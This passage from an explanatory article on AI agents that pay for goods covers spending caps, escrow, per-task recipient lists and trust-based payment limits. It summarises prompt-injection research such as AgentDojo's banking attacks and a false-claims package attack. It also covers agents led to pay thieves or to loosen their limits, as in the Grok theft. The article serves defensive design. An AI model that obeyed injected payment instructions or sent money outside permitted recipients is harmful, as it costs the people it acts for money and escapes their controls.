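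Real attackers also work under different conditions from those in the experiments, where nobody reported or removed the fake sellers. The operator of a live catalogue might delete a fake seller after the first complaints, which would lower the attacker's success rate. But a real attacker can raise that rate by testing many descriptions on the same models that buyers use and keeping the one that works best.

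The size of the market also limits losses. All the x402 transfers in the August week that Cryptopolitan reported were worth less than $370,000, so malicious sellers can't have taken more than that through x402 that week, however often agents chose them. Far more money moves through card and bank payments, so the same selection rate could cause much larger losses there.

Jones cites figures from Visa's risk unit, which recorded a rise of more than 450% in dark-web posts about AI agent tools over the six months to late 2025, and a 25% rise worldwide in malicious transactions started by bots. These figures don't measure losses from agents paying fake shops either. The posts show that criminals are discussing the tools, and the malicious transactions may include bots using stolen cards at honest shops.

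An owner with a recipient list can get a more useful estimate from the payments the list has blocked. Suppose the wallet refused 2,000 payments to unlisted sellers last month, and an employee investigates a random 100 of them and finds that three were to malicious sellers. That suggests about 60 attempted payments to malicious sellers, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be below 20 or above 150. The refusal log also contains each seller's price, so the owner can estimate how much money the list saved and compare it with the value of the legitimate purchases it blocked.

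## Paying unlisted sellers at limited risk

If an owner wants an agent to use new sellers, the policy engine can give unlisted sellers their own, much lower limits and leave the rules for approved sellers unchanged.

### A cap for each new seller and a cap for all of them

Suppose the consulting firm lets its 40 agents pay any unlisted seller up to $1, and all unlisted sellers together up to $50 a day. The engine handles each payment like this:

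1. It looks for the recipient on the approved list. If the seller is there, the seller's own cap applies and the engine skips the next two steps.
2. It adds the payment to everything the firm has already paid that address, and refuses if the sum exceeds $1.
3. It adds the payment to the day's total for all unlisted sellers, and refuses if the sum exceeds $50.
4. It saves the new totals and signs the payment.

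The agents have to share one total, because 40 agents with $50 each could lose $2,000 a day.

Suppose the agents find 120 new sellers a day and pay each $1. If 5% are malicious and the firm loses the whole dollar to each of those, the expected loss is 120 × 0.05 × $1 = $6 a day. That comes to $1,500 over 250 working days, compared with $300,000 for reviewing every seller. In the worst case, all 120 sellers are malicious and the firm loses $120 a day, or $50 with the total cap.

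If malicious sellers turned up independently of each other, the worst case would hardly matter. On about 99 days in 100, no more than 12 of the 120 would be malicious. But one attacker can pose as many sellers, and then the per-seller cap limits only what each fake identity can take:

| Fake sellers paid in one day | Loss with only the $1 cap | Loss with the $50 total cap as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $6 | $6 |
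| 120 | $120 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $50 |

The total cap also blocks honest sellers. If each purchase costs $1, the budget runs out after 50 purchases, and the engine refuses the other 70, most of them legitimate. An attacker could use up the budget early each morning and shut out every other newcomer. At four cents each, the recent x402 average, all 120 purchases would cost $4.80, so the cap would rarely block a purchase.

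The daily total resets, so an attacker who took $50 every working day would collect $12,500 in a year. A monthly cap of $200 would reduce that to $2,400. The firm could also have the engine stop all payments to unlisted sellers after several bad deliveries in a day.

### When a review pays for itself

A review saves money by catching malicious sellers before the firm pays them. If 5% of sellers are malicious and a $10 review catches 90% of them, it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the payment. The review therefore pays for itself on payments above about $222 ($10 ÷ 0.045). For the $8 dataset of heat pump sales, it would save an average of 36 cents.

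By this measure, a $1 cap on new sellers is much too strict. The firm could raise it to $10 and keep the $50 total, which would leave the worst-case loss unchanged and let an agent buy the dataset. With a total cap in place, the per-seller cap mainly determines how many new sellers can share the budget.

The $222 figure assumes that a malicious seller delivers nothing useful, that the firm never gets its money back, and that the review never rejects an honest seller. Different assumptions can move it a long way:

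| Change | Payment at which a review pays for itself |
|---|---|
| None | $222 |
| 1% of sellers are malicious | $1,111 |
| 50% of sellers are malicious | $22 |
| Chargebacks recover half of the losses | $444 |
| The review rejects 10% of honest sellers, and each lost purchase costs the firm 20% of the price | $385 |

The calculation also counts only the lost payment, not the damage a made-up figure could do in a client's report. The lost payment should include everything the firm would pay before noticing a problem, which may be one order if the seller delivers nothing but could be a year's purchases if it invents plausible credit reports.

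### Approval above an amount

The engine can also pay small amounts automatically and hold larger ones until a person approves them. The approver can allow one payment, add the seller to the list or refuse. If nobody answers, the engine refuses the payment. An x402 quote may expire while the agent waits, so the approval should cover a specific recipient and a maximum amount. The agent can then request a new quote under the same approval.

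An attacker can stay under the threshold by splitting a payment or using two identities. The engine should therefore apply the threshold to each seller's running total and also cap the combined total paid to all unlisted sellers.

A quick look costs less than a full review and may justify a lower threshold. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends one minute on each request and catches 30% of malicious sellers, the look saves more than it costs, on average, for payments above $1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.05), or about $67. The 30% is a guess, and the catch rate would probably fall if the employee had a hundred requests to read, as it did for the testers who approved Claude Code's commands.

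### Delayed payment and escrow

Paying an unlisted seller is safest after delivery. Some sellers send an invoice at the end of the month, so the buyer doesn't pay if nothing arrives. But few sellers will trust an unknown agent to pay later when it is a new customer. In the basic x402 flow, the agent signs the payment before it receives the data.

Escrow protects both sides by having a third party hold the money:

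1. The buyer pays into an escrow account or smart contract, which records the seller, the amount, the deadline and the condition for release.
2. The seller sees that the money is there and delivers.
3. The buyer checks the goods, then releases the money or opens a dispute.
4. An arbiter decides any dispute. If the seller delivers nothing by the deadline, the buyer gets the money back.

If the seller sends nothing, a buyer using escrow loses only the fees. Bad data is harder to deal with, because a buyer can't really return it. A dishonest buyer could keep good data and claim it was worthless, and a dishonest seller could send invented figures that look right. A $1 purchase isn't worth disputing if resolving the dispute costs $10 of somebody's time. A blockchain escrow also needs at least two transactions, one to deposit the money and one to release it, and their fees can exceed the price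 of a one-cent query.

The agent shouldn't release money from escrow on its own judgement, because the delivered file could contain a prompt injection telling it to. The owner also has to choose the escrow service, because a thief posing as a seller would propose one he controls.

### An intermediary that buys for the agent

The firm can approve one buying intermediary, and the agent sends it a request and a maximum price. The intermediary picks a seller it has checked, pays from its own account, passes on the goods and bills the firm. If the firm keeps $50 on deposit with the intermediary and has no other obligation to pay, it can't lose more than $50.

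How much an intermediary reduces the risk of buying from an unlisted seller depends on the contract. An intermediary that sells in its own name and refunds every bad purchase takes over the 5% expected loss, so it's worth a markup of about 5%, plus whatever the firm saves on reviews. If the intermediary only forwards money and accepts no responsibility, the firm pays a fee and keeps the risk. A listing crafted to fool the intermediary's software could also lead many customers to buy from the same thief.

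### Lists built for one task

The designs so far limit how much a stranger can receive. An owner can instead fix the permitted recipients for each task. If a user writes "pay Harbour Credit 5 USDC", ordinary software can look up Harbour Credit's stored address before the agent reads any outside text, and permit payments only to that address until the task ends. A prompt injection that the agent reads later can't add another recipient.

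This idea grew out of research on prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes 97 user tasks and 629 tests of whether an agent resists such attacks. Its banking part has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. One defence made the model choose the tools it needed before it saw any outside text. With this defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases, compared with nearly half for a similar attack on the undefended model.

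That defence limits which tools the agent can use, but not whom it can pay. In 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that needs a payment tool to pay the user's rent can use the same tool to pay a thief.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that included two of the same researchers, also controls the values that go into each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

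1. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program.
2. A separate model reads the outside text and extracts values from it, such as a price. It can't send instructions back to the planner.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks those labels.

A payment policy could therefore accept a recipient only from the user's request or the owner's address book. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, points out that outside text can still influence a choice the plan allows. If the plan is to buy from Shop A when it has stock and from Shop B otherwise, a false stock page can make the agent pay Shop B, but not Shop C.

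Some requests don't name the recipient. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must pay a bill stored in a file, using the account number given there. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the user's request justifies trusting the file, but the formal safeguards don't determine which account number the agent takes from it. If a thief had changed the number, the safeguards would still allow the payment to the thief. To catch this, the owner would need to compare the number with a stored supplier record.

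*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) applies task-specific rules to the same banking tests. It takes the permitted transfer recipients from the user's instruction and can check a named recipient against transaction records from before the attack. The model still controls any field the rules don't mark as sensitive, so an owner may need a separate cap on the amount.

A rule can also be too strict for an agent that reads the web. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo. One forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The other permits some of those actions if the values used in them come from acceptable sources. A research agent reads untrusted pages before almost every purchase, so the stricter policy would block nearly all its payments, including those to approved sellers.

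In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a fixed list of known payees on the banking tasks with two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. His policy blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and password changes. But neither model had completed an attack without the policy, so it didn't lower the attack success rate. The share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 100% to 80% because the policy refused one legitimate first payment to a new payee. With only 20 pairs of task and attack per condition, the size of that fall is a poor guide to other settings. A research agent restricted to a fixed list can't pay a new seller for the same reason.

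### When finding the seller is the task

All these rules need a recipient, or at least a trusted source for one, before the agent starts. A request to "buy monthly heat pump sales by country" contains neither. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes the same problem for an agent asked to add a software package to a program, when the package's name can only come from a catalogue. The agent can't do the task if the user must supply the name, but if it may use names from the catalogue, it may also use one that an attacker put there.

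In one experiment, a publisher's description falsely claimed that a competitor had stopped developing its package and that the publisher's own package was the replacement. The description contained no instruction to the agent. The attack worked in all 72 test cases on one agent and in 50.7% of decisions on a panel of 13 others, where the success rate ranged from zero to almost 100% depending on the model.

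The researchers propose checking who may make each claim. A publisher may describe its own package but may not say that someone else's has been abandoned. In their test, the check stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. It doesn't stop a publisher from lying about its own package, so a data seller who falsely praised its own figures would pass. The experiment covered packages, not payments.

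In *Environment Steering* (2026), a value that an agent must discover as it works has to appear in a named source, such as an email the agent has read. A separate judge then rejects the value if a prompt injection planted it there. These checks could stop an agent from paying an address that a hidden instruction inserted. They would still accept the address in a dishonest seller's ordinary listing, because it is the seller's real payment address and the listing contains no injection.

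A user's request can set a budget even if it can't identify the recipient. If the user asks an agent to "buy one dataset for up to $10", software can set a limit of one new seller, one payment and $10 before the agent reads anything. An attacker could then influence who receives the payment, but couldn't raise the limit or add a second payment.

### AgentValve

Ratings from earlier buyers might help an agent choose among unfamiliar sellers, but attackers can write ratings too. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a study of agent registries on three blockchains that flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as possible members of coordinated campaigns. One top rating was enough to lift a typical agent above the study's trust threshold, for a fee of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

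AgentValve, which the researchers proposed in October 2026, limits payments by how much trust connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose the firm has $10 of trust in Harbour Credit, and Harbour Credit has $10 of trust in a new data seller. The firm can then pay the new seller up to $10:

1. The firm's software, or a service it uses, finds one or more chains of participants that lead to the seller and have enough unused trust.
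2. A smart contract checks the chains, transfers the payment and reserves that amount of trust on every link.
3. If the firm reports a good purchase, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the firm to the seller, worth as much as the payment. If the firm complains, the reserved trust is gone for good. If it reports nothing before the deadline, the contract frees the trust and adds no new link.

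Every chain from an honest buyer to a fake seller must include a link from an honest participant to the attacker's group. The paper's example has two such links, worth 10 each, so honest buyers together can't have more than 20 at risk at one time. This limit stays the same when the attacker creates four more identities and gives them 1,000 of trust in one another. The firm's $50 cap, by contrast, protects only the firm.

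A new seller can join by paying a non-refundable fee to a "TrustRoot", a participant assumed to be honest, and receives trust equal to the fee. A thief who paid $10 to join and then stole $10 would gain nothing. To profit, he would have to earn more trust by delivering good data first, or cheat buyers who don't complain.

Both are possible because the limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, not to losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice that a credit report is invented, the deadline passes, the contract frees the trust, and the seller can use that trust again. AgentValve therefore depends on honest TrustRoots and on buyers who recognise fraud and report it in time.

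Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest participants by buying from honest sellers and then complaining. The design limits this damage to a multiple of what the attackers have paid honest participants. If chains can have up to ten links, that multiple is at most nine.

The researchers tested a prototype on a local Ethereum test network, using a graph of 1,055 participants built from real transactions. Adding up to 10,000 fake identities didn't increase the amount at risk, whereas under two simple rating systems the amount grew in proportion to the number of fake identities. This result mainly confirms that the software matches the mathematics, because the researchers held the links into the fake group constant.

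At the most generous settings reported, the system admitted 50 of 100 sampled payments, each worth at most about $12. Another 44 were impossible because the graph didn't contain enough trust. On larger, denser simulated networks, the system admitted nearly all payments when it could use several chains. Past transactions are only a rough substitute for trust, so the share admitted in a real market could fall anywhere between these results.

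On Ethereum, a payment over an existing direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, as much as or more than the average x402 purchase. AgentValve therefore makes more sense for a $10 dataset than for a one-cent query. The owner also has to block payments made to unlisted sellers outside the contract, and keep a cap on total spending in case the trust behind a seller was a mistake.

### Verifiable agent insurance

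Verifiable agent insurance, which Hua and colleagues also proposed in October 2026, pays a user after an agent has broken a rule. The money comes from the provider, the company that runs the agent:

1. The provider registers a promise, for example that the agent will pay only merchants on an approved list and never more than a set amount. It also chooses a payout and deposits a reserve in a smart contract. The contract stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the provider can't change them without registering a new promise.
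2. Recording software logs each of the agent's tool calls and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far.
3. A user who finds a forbidden payment files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the records to an independent verifier, who compares them with the fingerprints and applies the rule.
5. If the agent broke the promise, or the records are missing or altered, the contract pays the user and returns the bond. Otherwise, the provider receives the bond.

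The insurance applies only when the agent breaks a promised spending limit. If the promise allows the agent to spend $1 with any unlisted seller, the insurance doesn't cover a fraudulent sale for $1. The user would have a claim if the agent paid such a seller $20, or went over a promised total of $50 a day.

The payout is a fixed sum, however much the agent lost. In one example in the paper, the payout is 0.1 ETH and the reserve is 1 ETH, or about $250 and $2,500 at the exchange rate in the AgentValve paper. Each promise pays at most once per session, so a user whose agent paid 50 strangers in one session would receive one payout.

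Hua and colleagues argue that their payment rule could have covered the Grok theft, because the verdict would depend only on the recorded payment. The NFT that loosened Bankrbot's limits wouldn't have changed the registered promise. Grok's wallet could have received a payout, but the thief would have kept the tokens.

The researchers tested the rules on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. The rules detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the software for two of the sets to record more information, such as the user's approvals, in a fixed format. The false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

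The AgentDojo results are the most relevant to recipient lists, because the promises there restricted where the agent could send payments, emails and other data. The rules detected 399 of 427 successful attacks, or 93%, and raised 16 false alarms in 194 runs without an attack, or 8%. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request, but it wasn't on the stored list. A legitimate first payment to a new seller could cause the same kind of false alarm.

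False alarms could be expensive for a provider. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain a violation. At the AgentDojo rates, the rules would detect about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 800 other sessions. If every flagged session led to a $250 payout, the false alarms would cost about $200,000. AgentDojo's tasks aren't typical of normal use, so the real false-alarm rate could be much lower. Even so, a provider should record the user's own instructions as approvals before it offers large payouts.

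The design assumes that the verifier is honest, that the provider connects the recording software to every tool, and that the agent can't tamper with that software. If an agent pays through a general command line, the record may contain the command but not the recipient.

The reserve can also run out. A provider that knows how to trigger a violation could do so in its own sessions and claim the money back before its customers do. Users can check the reserve on the blockchain before they start, but a $2,500 reserve covers only ten $250 claims, and the contract pays claims in the order users file them.
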